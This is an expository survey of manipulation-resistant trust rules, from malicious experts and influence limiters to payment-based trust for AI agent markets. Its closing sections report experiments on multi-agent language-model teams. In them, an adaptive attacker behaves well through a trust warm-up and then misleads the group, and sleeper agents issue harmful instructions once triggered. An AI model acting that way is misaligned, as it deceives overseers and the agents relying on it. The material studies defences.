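*Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* (Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues, 2026) goes further by comparing the learner with strategies that respond to the past. It uses the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate. Two players with low ordinary regret end up defecting and earn 0.2 each per round. If both play tit for tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move, they earn 0.6. Yet tit for tat has high ordinary regret, because regret is calculated as if the other player would have kept cooperating with a defector. Ordinary regret is a poor measure for the buyer who walks away after the first fraud for the same reason, since it leaves out how her threat to leave keeps the seller honest.

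Tit for tat has low regret under the new measure, *repeated policy regret*. But Liu and colleagues prove that a learner can keep this regret low only if neither the opponent nor the comparison strategies have perfect memories. A fixed limit on how far back a player can look is not enough, because he can use his latest moves to remind himself of older events. Liu and colleagues therefore require the influence of old events to fade quickly, which excludes a buyer who never forgives.

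### Corrupted feedback

An attacker who does not control the learner's losses may still be able to distort what she sees. Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme (2018) motivate their model in *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions* with the example of click fraud. A website learns which advertisements people like by counting clicks on the ones it shows. A competitor's bot can make an advertisement look unpopular by repeatedly getting the site to display it and never clicking on it.

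In this model, each option has a fixed average reward, and the attacker alters some of the rewards before the learner sees them. His *corruption budget*, C, is the sum over all rounds of the largest change he makes to any option's reward in that round. Without corruption, a learner can find the best option quickly, and her regret over T rounds grows only like ln T. Standard algorithms do this by dropping an option as soon as it looks clearly worse than another. An attacker can therefore get the best option dropped for good by distorting a number of early rounds proportional only to ln T, and regret then grows in proportion to T.

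Lykouris and colleagues run several copies of such an algorithm at different speeds. The learner consults the slower copies rarely and at random, so they receive only a small part of the corruption, and they can overrule the faster ones. This limits regret to roughly k × C times its usual level, where k is the number of options and C is the total corruption. *Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (Gupta, Koren and Talwar, 2019) lowers the limit to roughly the usual regret plus k × C. If the usual regret is 500, k is 2 and C is 20, the limit falls from about 20,000 to about 540, ignoring constants and logarithms.

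The BARBAR algorithm divides the game into increasingly long periods. In each period, it estimates how far each option falls short of the best, using only results from the previous period. It then tries the options that seem worse less often, but never drops any of them. False results therefore have a limited effect, and the learner can return to the best option if they made it look bad. The learner doesn't need to know C, but the attacker has to choose each round's changes before seeing which option the learner picks.

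Any learner who does about as well as possible on clean data must suffer some loss in proportion to C. This also holds for *linear bandits*, in which d features describe each option and the average reward is a weighted sum of those features. The best limits for linear bandits have the form d × √T + d × C. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions* (2026) proves a limit with the same d × C term when the underlying rewards are also arbitrary and the attacker sees the learner's choice before altering the result.

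That work assumes that the learner knows the budget. *A Jointly Efficient and Near-Optimal Algorithm for Heteroskedastic Generalized Linear Bandits* (2026) explains that if she doesn't, an attacker can make her regret grow in proportion to T with a budget of about 1/d of her regret on clean data. If her clean regret is d × √T, that budget is about 1,000 over a million rounds.

### The malicious expert

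A dishonest adviser usually has no fixed budget for lies, but each one can cost him weight. The model of Etesami and colleagues is the one described earlier, in which the learner averages the reports of a malicious expert, who knows every outcome, and an honest one, who is right with probability μ. Let ε be the share of its weight that an expert keeps after a mistake, and call the malicious expert's weight divided by the honest one's his *odds*. The odds start at 1 and change in only two cases:

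he lies and the honest expert is right: new odds = ε × old odds

he tells the truth and the honest expert is wrong: new odds = old odds / ε

If the malicious expert's share of the total weight is w, lying raises the learner's loss in that round by exactly w compared with telling the truth, whatever the value of μ. He therefore gives up little by telling the truth when w is small.

Etesami and colleagues first assume that he has to choose all his reports in advance. They prove that lying in every round is then nearly optimal in a long game. Over N rounds, it costs the learner

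(1 − μ) × N + an extra amount below 1/2 + ε/(1 + ε) + ε²/(1 + ε²) + …

The first term is the honest expert's expected number of mistakes. The lies add the extra amount before the malicious expert loses his influence. When ε is 1/2, this extra amount is at most about 1.26, however long the game lasts.

They conclude that multiplicative weights is not very robust, since even a naive attacker can do almost as much damage as a clever one. But their formula shows that the damage is small. If a second honest expert of the same accuracy replaced the malicious one, the learner would still lose (1 − μ) × N on average. The constant liar increases that average loss by at most 1.26.

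In a long game, the malicious expert can do slightly more damage by lying about as often as the honest expert makes mistakes in the first half, then lying in every round of the second. If μ is 0.8, he lies once, reports truthfully four times, and repeats this cycle until the halfway point. The cycle keeps the two experts' weights roughly level, and he tells each lie when his weight is highest. In games of 10 to 26 rounds, Etesami and colleagues found that this strategy did almost as much damage as the best one.

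All this depends on the malicious expert knowing the outcomes. If he has no information about them, his best strategy is provably to report 0 or 1 at random.

*On the price of exact truthfulness in incentive-compatible online learning* (2024) belongs to a different line of research, on experts who misreport to gain more weight. A learner can discourage them with an update that rewards experts for reporting what they believe, but that wouldn't stop a malicious expert, who is willing to give up weight to do damage.

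### An attacker who watches his weight

An adaptive attacker decides in each round whether to lie, after seeing how the weights have moved. His problem is the Bellman equation from the start. With n rounds left, V(n, w) is the larger of

lie: 1 − μ + μw + μ × V(n − 1, lower w) + (1 − μ) × V(n − 1, w)

truth: (1 − μ)(1 − w) + (1 − μ) × V(n − 1, higher w) + μ × V(n − 1, w)

The number of possible histories grows exponentially with the length of the game, but many histories lead to the same weight because the odds are always a power of ε. A game of 1,000 rounds has only about a million combinations of round and weight. Etesami and colleagues show that the time to solve the problem grows no faster than N³.

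Suppose μ is 0.8, ε is 1/2 and the attacker has a third of the weight. Solving the equation shows that he should lie if six rounds remain but tell the truth if seven remain, because the extra round gives him more time to use any weight he regains.

Bayraktar and colleagues prove that an adaptive attacker can cost the learner more than 1 − μ per round, however long the game lasts, using a plan with only two weights. With the same values of μ and ε, he lies when his share is 1/2 and tells the truth when it is 1/3:

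- At 1/2, he costs the learner 0.6 on average. The honest expert is right 80 per cent of the time, and his share then falls to 1/3.
- At 1/3, he costs her about 0.13. The honest expert is wrong 20 per cent of the time, and his share then returns to 1/2.

In the long run, the malicious expert spends a fifth of the rounds at 1/2 and the rest at 1/3, so the learner loses about 0.227 per round. Over 10,000 rounds, she loses about 2,267, compared with 2,001 if he always lies.

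A harsher penalty makes this plan more effective. If an expert keeps only 1 per cent of its weight after a mistake, the attacker's share drops from 1/2 to about 0.01 after a lie. The learner then relies almost entirely on the honest expert, whose next mistake restores the attacker's share to 1/2. With this penalty, she loses about 0.278 per round. Bayraktar and colleagues also prove that no adaptive attacker can push her average loss above 1 − μ², which is 0.36 here.

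They propose a defence in which the penalty shrinks over time. In round t, each expert's weight is

e^(−η × mistakes so far), with η = √(8 × ln 2 / t)

An extra mistake reduces an expert's weight by about 21 per cent around round 100 and by 2.3 per cent around round 10,000. By then, the attacker has almost the same weight when he lies as when he is honest, so he gains almost nothing by alternating. Over 10,000 rounds, the learner's total loss exceeds the honest expert's by at most about 118, and her average loss approaches 1 − μ.

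It matters that the learner recalculates both weights from all past mistakes at the current rate. Bayraktar and colleagues write the rule as a running update, in which each old penalty keeps its original size, but the theorem they rely on covers only the recalculated version. A malicious expert could exploit the running update by being honest for the first 64 per cent of a long game, while the honest expert's mistakes carry heavy penalties, and lying for the rest, when his own penalties are light. With μ at 0.8, the learner would lose an average of about 0.36 per round.

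### One round that matters more

These results assume that every round has the same stake. To see what changes when stakes differ, suppose that the honest expert is always right and that each mistake halves an expert's weight. The malicious expert then can't increase his share of the weight, since telling the truth only preserves it. If every stake is 1, his first lie causes the learner a loss of 1/2, his second 1/3, his third 1/5, and so on, for a total of about 1.26 even if he lies forever. He gains nothing by delaying his lies, since each causes the same loss whenever he tells it.

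Now suppose that round ten has a stake of 100. The table shows the learner's losses over the first ten rounds.

| Malicious expert's plan | Loss in rounds 1–9 | Loss in round 10 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lies in every round | 1.261 | 0.195 | 1.456 |
| Lies in rounds 1 and 10 | 0.5 | 33.333 | 33.833 |
| Lies only in round 10 | 0 | 50 | 50 |

The seller does about 34 times as much damage by waiting as by lying throughout. A single early lie gains him 0.5 but loses him almost 17 in round ten. In general, he should save his first lie for a later round if the stake there is more than three times the present one. When the buyer counted both honest and false reports, the threshold was one and a half, because honesty then also raised the seller's weight.

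The malicious expert gains even more by waiting if the honest expert makes mistakes. With μ at 0.8, nine honest rounds raise the malicious expert's share to about 0.75 on average. If he then lies in round ten, the learner loses about 80 in that round, compared with 21 if he has been lying all along. She would have lost 20 by following the honest expert alone.

Planning therefore matters most when stakes differ between rounds and the learner's weight on the expert does not depend on them. With equal stakes and μ at 0.8, the simple adaptive plan raises the learner's loss by 13 per cent. When one round has a large stake, a plan that requires only patience nearly quadruples her loss in that round.

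Ordinary regret includes the loss of 50, since the honest expert lost nothing. But the usual bounds on regret assume losses between 0 and 1. If one stake is 100, the bounds become 100 times larger, so they allow a loss of 50.

The shrinking penalty does more harm when several large stakes come late in a long game. By round 10,000, the malicious expert would have to lie about 30 times to halve his odds, so he could lie in several valuable rounds and keep most of his influence. A penalty proportional to the stake would cut his weight sharply after the first of those lies, but to reduce the damage from that first lie, the learner has to limit his influence before the round begins.

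## Trust rules with a proven limit on damage

A learner can limit the damage each source can do by giving it a budget for harm, without estimating how likely it is to lie. The rules described so far offer other protections, but they don't stop a trusted source from doing great harm with one well-timed lie. The con-resistant update punishes repeated lies more and more severely, low swap regret caps what an opponent earns, and the shrinking penalty for malicious experts keeps the learner's average loss low when stakes are equal.

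*Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits* (Resnick and Sami, 2008) describes the *influence limiter*, a budget rule designed for recommender systems, which use other people's ratings to predict what a user will like. People were already selling votes on the news site Digg, and on many sites one person could vote from any number of accounts.

### A budget for harm

Suppose the collector uses a service that predicts whether a camera works, on a scale from 0 to 1. The service takes in appraisers' reports one at a time, and its error is the squared distance between the prediction and the outcome. The influence limiter then works as follows:

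1. Give each appraiser an allowance of c/n. Here n is the number of false identities the service wants to withstand, and c is the most damage it will accept from all of them together.
2. When an appraiser reports, move the prediction towards his report, but only so far that the error cannot rise by more than his allowance.
3. Once the collector knows whether the camera works, calculate how much his report raised or lowered the error at the moment it arrived.
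4. Add any reduction in error to his allowance, or subtract any increase.

An appraiser's allowance equals c/n, plus the good he has done, minus the harm. Step 2 keeps it from falling below zero, so his harm can't exceed his good by more than c/n. Together, n false identities can therefore do at most c more harm than good, however they coordinate and whenever they lie. An attacker can still build up influence through honesty, but beyond the starting allowance, he can do no more harm with it than the good he did to earn it.

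With n = 1,000 and c = 1, each appraiser starts with an allowance of 0.001. A damage of 1 is the difference between a perfect prediction and a completely wrong one. A simple way to carry out step 2 is to use the allowance as the fraction of the distance the prediction moves, with a maximum of 1. Since the squared error is never more than 1, the move raises the error by at most that fraction.

If the prediction is 0.5 and a new appraiser reports that the camera works, the service moves the prediction to 0.5005. If he is right, the error falls by about 0.0005 and his allowance grows to 0.0015. The table shows how his influence grows if he is always right and the prediction is 0.5 before each report.

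| Accurate reports so far | Share of the way his next report moves the prediction |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% |
| 5 | 0.8% |
| 10 | 5.7% |
| 15 | 38% |
| 19 | 100% |

Suppose he lies after 15 accurate reports, calling a working camera broken. The prediction drops from 0.5 to 0.31, which raises the error by 0.23. But his earlier reports had reduced the error by 0.38 in total, so the collector is still better off for having listened to him. His allowance falls to 0.15, which limits the damage his next lie can do.

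This calculation treats all cameras as equal. If 19 accurate reports about box cameras gave an appraiser full influence over the prediction for a Leica, he could do far more harm than good in dollars. The service can prevent this by multiplying each error by the stake. An accurate report about a 20-dollar box camera then earns him at most 5 dollars of allowance. Misleading the collector completely about a 5,000-dollar Leica does 3,750 dollars of harm, so he would first have to help her with at least 750 box cameras. The proof still works, with c now in dollars, but the service must know the stake before it decides how much influence to give him.

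### What honest appraisers lose

The service also limits the influence of trustworthy appraisers. The 19 accurate reports in the table reduce the total error by only about 1.2, instead of the 4.75 they would have without a limit. The service therefore loses about 3.5 in error reduction.

Withstanding a million false identities instead of a thousand, with c still at 1, makes the starting allowance a thousand times smaller. But the allowance grows by about half with each accurate report while it is small, so an honest appraiser needs only 17 more reports to reach full influence, or 36 in all. The loss rises to about 7.8. Resnick and Sami prove that, in general, the information discarded from each honest source is at most of order

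log(n/c)

They also prove a matching lower bound: any rule that limits the damage from n identities to c must, in the worst case, discard this much information from each honest source. The attack in the proof is random noise. If 1,000 fake appraisers toss coins to choose their reports, about one of them will be right ten times in a row. A service that fully trusted anyone with ten correct reports would then trust a fake that had only guessed. With a million fakes, about one would be right 20 times in a row. An honest appraiser's early record looks just like a lucky guesser's, so the service has to discount both.

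If an attacker can create unlimited identities, some fake will match any record, however long. To limit the damage, the starting allowance would have to be zero, but an appraiser with no influence can never do any good and so can never earn more. Resnick and Sami conclude that a recommender that withstood any number of false identities would have to ignore all ratings.

### Harm that appears later

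Resnick and Sami point out a gap in their guarantee. The influence limiter measures only how each report immediately changes the prediction, so it misses any effect on how the service treats later reports. Such effects are easy to plan because recommender systems often use well-known formulas. For example, an attacker might submit a rating that does no immediate harm but causes the formula to process the next honest rating incorrectly. The prediction would go wrong only when the honest rating arrived, so the honest appraiser would lose allowance for it.

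Even without such tricks, an attacker can profit from reporting first. If he gives the verdicts that honest appraisers would have given a minute later, he gets the credit for improving the prediction. The honest appraisers then have nothing left to correct, so their allowances barely grow, and they may be unable to fix the prediction when he finally lies.

One way to close the gap is to prove a limit on the learner's total loss, which includes any delayed effects. Yu, Shi and colleagues (2009), in *DSybil*, do this for a user, Alice, who repeatedly picks one item from a set of good and bad ones, such as news stories. Other people vote for items they consider good. Every voter starts with zero trust, and the rule is:

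- If the voters for some item have a combined trust of at least 1, recommend that item. Otherwise, recommend one at random.
- If the recommended item is bad, halve the trust of everyone who voted for it.
- If it is good and its voters had a combined trust below 1, divide half a unit of trust among those who had none, then double the trust of all its voters.
- If it is good and its voters already had a combined trust of at least 1, change nothing.

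Because of the last step, an attacker gains nothing by voting for an item that trusted voters have already picked out, even if he votes first. A successful random pick can create at most two units of trust for false identities. The half unit for newcomers doubles to one, and voters who already had just under one unit between them gain almost one more. False identities lose at least half a unit for each bad item they get recommended through trust, so one successful random pick can lead to at most four bad recommendations.

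The number of successful random picks is limited too, provided that a few honest voters with Alice's taste, called guides, vote for most of the good items. Each time a random pick succeeds, trust in the guides who voted for it doubles, and soon a guide's vote is enough for a recommendation. Suppose half of all items are good, three guides cover 60 per cent of the good ones, and up to 1,000 honest people vote on an item. The expected number of bad recommendations over Alice's lifetime as a user is then at most 550 with up to a million false votes per item, and at most 800 with a billion. Yu and colleagues' formula gives 440 and 640 because it leaves out the doubling of the half unit.

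Yu and colleagues also simulated the rule with a year of voting data from Digg. With up to 10 billion false votes per item and an average of 1,239 honest ones, about 12 per cent of recommendations were bad. If Alice had used the system for a month before the attack began, the share fell to 4 per cent.

This is compatible with Resnick and Sami's impossibility result because it relies on guides and on a limit on the number of false votes per item. Yu and colleagues suggest enforcing that limit by making voters' computers solve a one-minute puzzle every week once an item attracts too many votes. The rule counts bad recommendations regardless of their value, so an attacker can still save his votes for an expensive item such as a Leica.

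### Trust among people who rarely meet

An influence limit is useful only if the learner hears from the same source many times. *Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* (Christiano, 2014) studies large communities in which two people may never meet twice. In each round, two of N users are chosen at random and interact if both agree. Each then receives a payoff between −ρ and ρ and learns only their own payoff.

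In the main example, Alice can do Bob a favour that costs her 1. The favour benefits him by slightly more than 1 on average, but each time he gets either ρ or nothing. If he reports no benefit, other users can't tell whether he was unlucky, Alice only pretended to help, or he is lying.

Christiano's protocol keeps a table with a probability of interacting for every pair of users. All the probabilities start at 1. After each round, a learning algorithm chooses two numbers for each pair, a *cut* and a *join*, and the protocol applies the update

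new probability = (1 − join − cut) × old probability + join

If a pair's probability is 0.9, a cut of 0.2 alone lowers it to 0.72, and a join of 0.2 alone raises it to 0.92. The algorithm learns from the payoffs users report. As in Exp3, the protocol divides each payoff by the probability that the interaction would take place.

The protocol never has to identify the honest users. Suppose some group of them is earning much less than it would if its members always dealt with one another and never with outsiders. Joining every pair inside the group and cutting every link to outsiders would then raise the group's payoff. But the learning algorithm guarantees that no fixed pattern of cuts and joins would have done much better than the ones it chose, so no group of honest users can be earning that much less. The argument also requires the table to change slowly, so the protocol always leaves every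 pair a small chance of interacting.

Write k for the number of rounds per user. The guarantee is that the members of any group who follow the protocol together earn at least

(what they would earn by dealing only with one another) − (a constant) × ρ × N × k^(2/3)

This holds for every such group at once. For example, collectors who love Soviet cameras and collectors who hate them can use the same system, and each group will do almost as well as if it had excluded the other.

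Each dishonest user therefore adds a loss of order ρ × k^(2/3). Ignoring the constant, this is 100 × ρ after 1,000 rounds per user and 10,000 × ρ after a million, so the loss per round falls from 0.1 × ρ to 0.01 × ρ. Christiano proves that no protocol can reduce the loss below order ρ × √k, or about 32 × ρ after 1,000 rounds, because the honest users need that much evidence to identify a dishonest one. The loss per dishonest user doesn't depend on the number of users or on how the dishonest ones coordinate.

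Favours create a further problem, since one user loses and the other gains. Christiano gives each user digital wealth, which rises when he helps others and falls when they help him. The learning algorithm receives the average of the two users' payoffs, weighted by wealth. Suppose a favour lowers Alice's payoff by 1 and raises Bob's by 1.5. If both have a wealth of 1, the average is 0.25, and the algorithm encourages the favour. If Bob has taken so many favours that his wealth is down to 0.1, the average is about −0.77, and the algorithm starts to discourage favours to him. This version works only if honest users have equal expected payoffs when they meet, for example because each is equally likely to be the one who can help.

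*Provably manipulation-resistant reputation systems* (Christiano, 2016), a later version of the work, focuses on users who decide whether to deal with a resource, such as a shop. Its system reaches nearly optimal behaviour after a constant number of interactions per user, even if most users are malicious.

Christiano estimates that the 2014 version of the protocol needs tens of thousands of interactions per user before its guarantee is useful for favours, and that tighter bounds might reduce this to hundreds. Because the guarantee depends on the total number of interactions, dishonest users can weaken it by inventing interactions among themselves. The protocol also assumes that interactions happen one at a time. Honest users can gain by slightly understating their payoffs, and Christiano shows that, in general, no protocol could offer this guarantee and also make complete honesty each user's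 best response.

### What the two guarantees require

The influence limiter and Christiano's protocol make different demands:

| | Influence limiter | Christiano's protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Checking outcomes | The learner checks many reports from the same source | Each user reports his own payoff, which can be very noisy, and need never meet the same person twice |
| Unequal stakes | The learner multiplies errors by the stake | Payoffs share one unit, but the cost grows with the largest possible payoff |
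| False identities | Up to n identities do at most c damage in total | Any number may join, but each one adds to the cost |

The two methods differ greatly in how well they protect against false identities. With c at 1, a thousand false identities can do at most 1 unit of damage in total under the influence limiter, however long they stay. Under Christiano's protocol, they could do up to 100,000 × ρ of damage to the honest users over 1,000 rounds per user, again ignoring the constant. Christiano acknowledges that influence limits give stronger protection against each false identity, and presents the weaker limit as a tradeoff for working where people rarely hear from the same source twice.

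A rare large stake weakens Christiano's guarantee for everyone. If most deals are worth 20 dollars but one could cost a user 5,000, ρ has to be 5,000, and the cost per dishonest user becomes 250 times as large. Christiano leaves open whether a protocol could do better when honest users would never cause the large loss, as with an assault.

### When identities cost almost nothing

Both guarantees depend on the number of false identities, and an attacker may be able to create them for free. *Deliberative Curation* (2026), a protocol for AI agents that maintain a shared knowledge base, gives every newcomer the same small voting weight. The influence an attacker gains from m identities is therefore at most proportional to m times that weight. But if a newcomer's vote counts for a hundredth of an established reviewer's, 1,000 new agents can outvote nine established reviewers, and one program can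 start thousands of agents. A waiting period for newcomers only delays a patient attacker, so the protocol calls for other measures, such as limits on how fast new identities can join.

A learner's own experience can make up for some of this. *Manipulation Robustness of Collaborative Filtering Systems* (2009) considers a common class of recommender systems, called linear, and proves that the distortion of a user's predictions is at most

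(1/m) × ln(1/(1 − r))

where m is the number of products the user has rated and r is the share of all the data that comes from manipulators. Each rating she gives makes it clearer whether her taste resembles the honest data or the false data. After 20 ratings, the limit is 0.035 if half of the data is false and 0.35 if 99.9 per cent is. It therefore grows only tenfold when false data goes from equalling the honest data to outnumbering it by about a thousand to one. As r approaches 1, however, the limit grows without bound.

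*MeritRank* (2022) proposes a standard that limits how much an attacker gains from fake identities, often called sybils, instead of how many he creates. He can create as many fake accounts and transactions between them as he likes, but linking them to an honest user requires a real contribution. A reputation system is *sybil tolerant* if the attacker's gain from the fakes is at most a constant multiple of the reputation he earned through honest work.

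### Trust budgets in dollars

A learner can meet such a standard by measuring trust in money. Suppose the collector and a friend are each willing to risk 1,000 dollars on a dealer. The dealer opens 50 more shops under false names and vouches for each one for a million dollars. If buyers deal with an unknown shop only through a chain of people who vouch for it, and each payment uses up part of every promise along the chain, the dealer and all his shops can take at most 2,000 dollars in total. Opening more shops doesn't raise this limit, because every chain includes one of the two original promises.

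The largest amount that can pass through such a network is its *maximum flow*. Bazaar, an earlier system for protecting online marketplaces, treated a purchase as safe only if the maximum flow between buyer and seller was larger than the price. Two recent systems adapt this idea to AI agents that buy services from one another.

Zhang, Luo and Kate (2026) wrote *AgentValve* in response to how cheaply an attacker can manipulate ordinary ratings in these markets. They cite Xiong and colleagues, who measured a public registry of AI agents and found that a single top rating was enough to lift the typical rated agent above a trust threshold of 90. Submitting one rating cost between 0.25 and 5.5 cents, depending on the blockchain.

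In AgentValve, each payment reserves an equal amount of trust along the route from buyer to seller. The trust becomes available again if the buyer is satisfied or gives neutral feedback, but is permanently lost if she reports a bad outcome. At any time, the clients of honest agents can therefore lose at most the total trust that honest agents have extended to dishonest ones. Zhang and colleagues tested this on a network built from eight months of Ethereum transactions, with up to 10,000 false identities, and losses stayed within the limit.

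Reserving trust gives a malicious buyer a new way to attack: he could give honest sellers bad feedback to destroy the trust between honest agents. AgentValve makes such a buyer pay honest sellers before he can use any route through them, and it limits the length of routes. If a route can have at most four links, he can destroy at most three dollars of trust between honest agents for each dollar he pays.

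A budget in dollars also stops the camera seller from using small sales to get full trust for a large one. If a buyer trusted him only up to the amount she had already spent with him on good cameras, 98 sales at 20 dollars would earn him 1,960 dollars of trust, too little for a 5,000-dollar Leica. He could still make those sales honestly, cheat her once for 1,960 dollars and leave, so the budget limits her loss but doesn't make honesty his best plan. It allows more damage than the influence limiter, under which the harm he does could exceed the good by at most his starting allowance.

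*Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) uses payments to rate sellers the buyer has never dealt with. Its strictest rating is the maximum flow from the sellers she already pays, through their other customers, to the new seller. Suppose she has spent 100 dollars at a film laboratory. A fraudster creates a fake customer, who spends 1 dollar at the laboratory and 1,000 dollars at the fraudster's own shop. The shop's rating is 1, because the flow can't exceed the smallest payment on the route. To raise it to 50, he would have to spend 50 dollars at the laboratory.

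This rating often produces ties, so Ramji and colleagues developed two looser versions and tested them on 66 million payments by AI agents, worth 6.1 million dollars in total. For 23.6 per cent of buyers, the version that predicted best gave first place to the seller they chose next, compared with 3.7 per cent when sellers were ranked by number of customers. In simulated attacks on 813 buyers, manipulating this version cost 20 per cent of what those buyers had spent, compared with 0.9 per cent for a standard rule that counts shared customers.

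The security proofs assume that the attacker controls none of the sellers the buyer already uses. But a patient attacker could first gain the buyer as a customer with a cheap, honest service, then use that service to vouch for his other shops. The cost estimate treats money spent at honest sellers as lost, although the attacker receives services in return. And since the rating doesn't limit the size of the buyer's next purchase, a large enough sale could cover the cost of the attack.

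A deposit can remove the profit from such a sale. *Tempting the Agent* (2026) models an AI agent that can abandon a bad reputation and start again under a new name. The agent compares what it could take now with the future income from its reputation, and a deposit tied to the value of the business it handles adds to what it would lose. Suppose a seller's good name is worth 1,000 dollars more to him than a new one. If he took 5,000 dollars for a Leica and disappeared, he would gain a net 4,000 dollars, so a deposit of just over 4,000 dollars would deter him. Christiano also suggests deposits to discourage false identities, with a refund when an interaction goes well. Deposits also tie up honest sellers' money, and a seller who has only owned a few box cameras may not have 4,000 dollars to put down.

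## Experiments on trust weights among language-model agents

Most trust rules for teams of language models lack the proofs that influence limits have, so the evidence for them comes from experiments. Each *agent* in such a team is a language model with its own instructions. The agents read one another's messages and may revise their answers in response, so one agent that keeps arguing for a wrong answer can mislead the rest. Abedini, Mavali and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors*, tested whether trust weights can prevent this.

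### How one agent sways a group

They describe the spread of opinions with a model from the social sciences that Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen published in 1990. An agent's opinion is a list of probabilities, one for each possible answer. After each round of messages, it becomes

new opinion = γ × initial opinion + (1 − γ) × α × current opinion + (1 − γ) × (1 − α) × weighted average of the other agents' opinions

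Here γ measures how firmly the agent holds to its initial opinion, and α measures how slowly it moves away from its current one. The average uses trust weights that add up to 1.

Suppose γ is 0.2 and α is 0.5. Five honest agents start certain of the right answer, and one attacker always gives the same wrong one. If the honest agents give the attacker a twentieth of their trust, their belief in the wrong answer settles at about 9 per cent. That belief settles at about 29 per cent if the attacker gets a fifth of their trust, and at 50 per cent if it gets half.

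If γ is zero, a low trust weight only delays the attacker, because nothing ties the honest agents to their initial opinions and the attacker eventually convinces them all. The attacker also gains from a central position. In a *star* network, all messages pass through one agent in the middle. If that agent is the attacker, belief in its answer settles at 67 per cent in this example, because the other agents hear only from the attacker and give it all their trust.

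Abedini and colleagues compared the model with discussions among agents running on six language models, including GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash. The agents answered 100 common-sense questions and 100 questions about which software tool suited a request, each with five possible answers. In every group, one agent had instructions to defend a wrong answer. The agents discussed each question for ten rounds and reported their probabilities for the answers in each round. They did not use the equation, but when fitted to their opinions up to round seven, it explained between 77 and 97 per cent of the variation in the last three rounds, depending on the language model and the task.

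The *attack success rate* is the share of honest agents' answers that start out right and end up wrong, on questions they all get right without an attacker. In groups of six, it averaged 0.65 with the attacker at the centre of a star network, 0.33 when every agent could talk to every other, and 0.24 with the attacker at the edge of a star network. The equation predicts the same ranking of the three arrangements.

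### Trust frozen after a warm-up

In the trust experiments, an operator who knows the answers to some questions sets the weights. The operator scores each agent's first answer, before the agent has read any messages, and attaches the resulting weight to everything that agent sends. The other agents have instructions to follow highly trusted agents instead of the majority. Abedini and colleagues tried three rules:

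- *Warm-up*: the agents first answer ten test questions. An agent's weight is the square of the share it gets right, and it never changes afterwards.
- *Occasional updates*: every agent starts with a weight of 0.5, and the operator updates the weights on a random 20 per cent of the real questions.
- *Both*: the warm-up sets the starting weights, and the occasional updates then adjust them.

The test used two attackers. The *static* attacker defends wrong answers from the start. The *adaptive* attacker knows when the warm-up takes place, answers correctly until it ends, and defends wrong answers after that. The table gives the attack success rates for the five language models in this test.

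| Attacker and trust rule | Ministral 3 14B | Qwen3 235B | GPT-5 mini | GPT-OSS 120B | MiniMax M2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static, no trust weights | 0.49 | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Static, occasional updates | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.16 |
| Static, warm-up | 0.21 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Adaptive, warm-up | 0.78 | 0.61 | 0.83 | 0.95 | 0.46 |
| Adaptive, both | 0.36 | 0.08 | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.17 |

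Trust weights helped against the static attacker in every case but one, but frozen weights were much worse than no weights against the adaptive attacker. The attacker succeeded at rates of 0.61 to 0.95 with four of the models and 0.46 with MiniMax M2.5.

The formula for the weights helps to explain this. An attacker that answers all ten test questions correctly gets a weight of 1, while an honest agent that gets eight right gets only 0.64, so the group trusts the attacker more. GPT-OSS 120B was the hardest model to mislead without trust weights and the easiest with frozen ones. It may have adhered more closely than the other models to the instruction to believe trusted agents, but the experiment did not test this.

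Occasional updates after the warm-up undid much of the damage, cutting the attack's success rate from 0.83 to 0.35 with GPT-5 mini and from 0.95 to 0.15 with GPT-OSS 120B. The operator chooses which questions to check at random, so the attacker can't behave well only on those. But the attacker keeps its full weight until the first check, which comes on the fifth question on average.

Abedini and colleagues see a trade-off between speed and resistance to manipulation. A warm-up produces useful weights before the real work begins, but it also creates a period when good behaviour is especially useful to an attacker. Relying only on occasional updates avoids this, but the weights take longer to become accurate. They suggest combining a warm-up with occasional updates as a practical compromise.

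Their figures better support using occasional updates alone. Without a warm-up, the adaptive attacker has nothing to wait for and behaves like the static one, so its success rates should be those in the second row. For all five models, these rates are lower than those under the combined rule, though by only 0.01 for two of them. For GPT-5 mini, the rate is 0.02, compared with 0.35 under the combined rule. The combined rule also left three of the five models easier to mislead than they were with no trust weights.

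Neither rule has been tested against an attacker that plans around the updates. The adaptive attacker here changes its behaviour once and then defends wrong answers on every question, whatever happens to its weight. An attacker that planned ahead could answer most questions correctly and give wrong answers only on the most important ones. The experiment could not measure this strategy because every question counted equally. The updates also depend only on an agent's first answer, not on what it argues later.

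### A heavier penalty for harmful acts

*DynaTrust* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) updates trust after every instruction it checks. It is designed to stop *sleeper agents*, which work normally until a trigger sets off harmful behaviour.

A small language model screens each instruction that one agent sends to another. Unless the instruction is clearly harmless, a jury of agents with relevant expertise votes on whether to block it, and each vote counts in proportion to the juror's trust and stated confidence. The sender's trust is

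a / (a + b)

In the simplest case, a safe instruction adds 1 to a, and an unsafe one adds Ψ to b, where Ψ is much larger than 1. This is count-based trust with extra weight on bad outcomes. If trust in an agent falls below 0.3, the system replaces the agent with a copy that has the same role but none of its memory.

Li and colleagues tested DynaTrust on teams of coding agents, using four software frameworks and five language models. They mixed one harmful trigger with every five ordinary tasks. DynaTrust blocked 92.4 per cent of the attacks, compared with 48.7 per cent for an earlier defence, AgentShield. Isolating every agent after its first failed check blocked slightly more (94.8 per cent), but the teams then completed only 66.5 per cent of their ordinary tasks. They completed 84.9 per cent with DynaTrust and 85.4 per cent with no defence.

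The trust update accounts for part of this success. Without it, the system blocked about 80 per cent of attacks and wrongly flagged 6.6 per cent of ordinary tasks instead of about 2 per cent.

However, Li and colleagues did not optimise their attackers against the update. The triggers arrived at random, and the agents reacted to them regardless of how much trust they had, so a fixed error rate would describe these agents fairly well.

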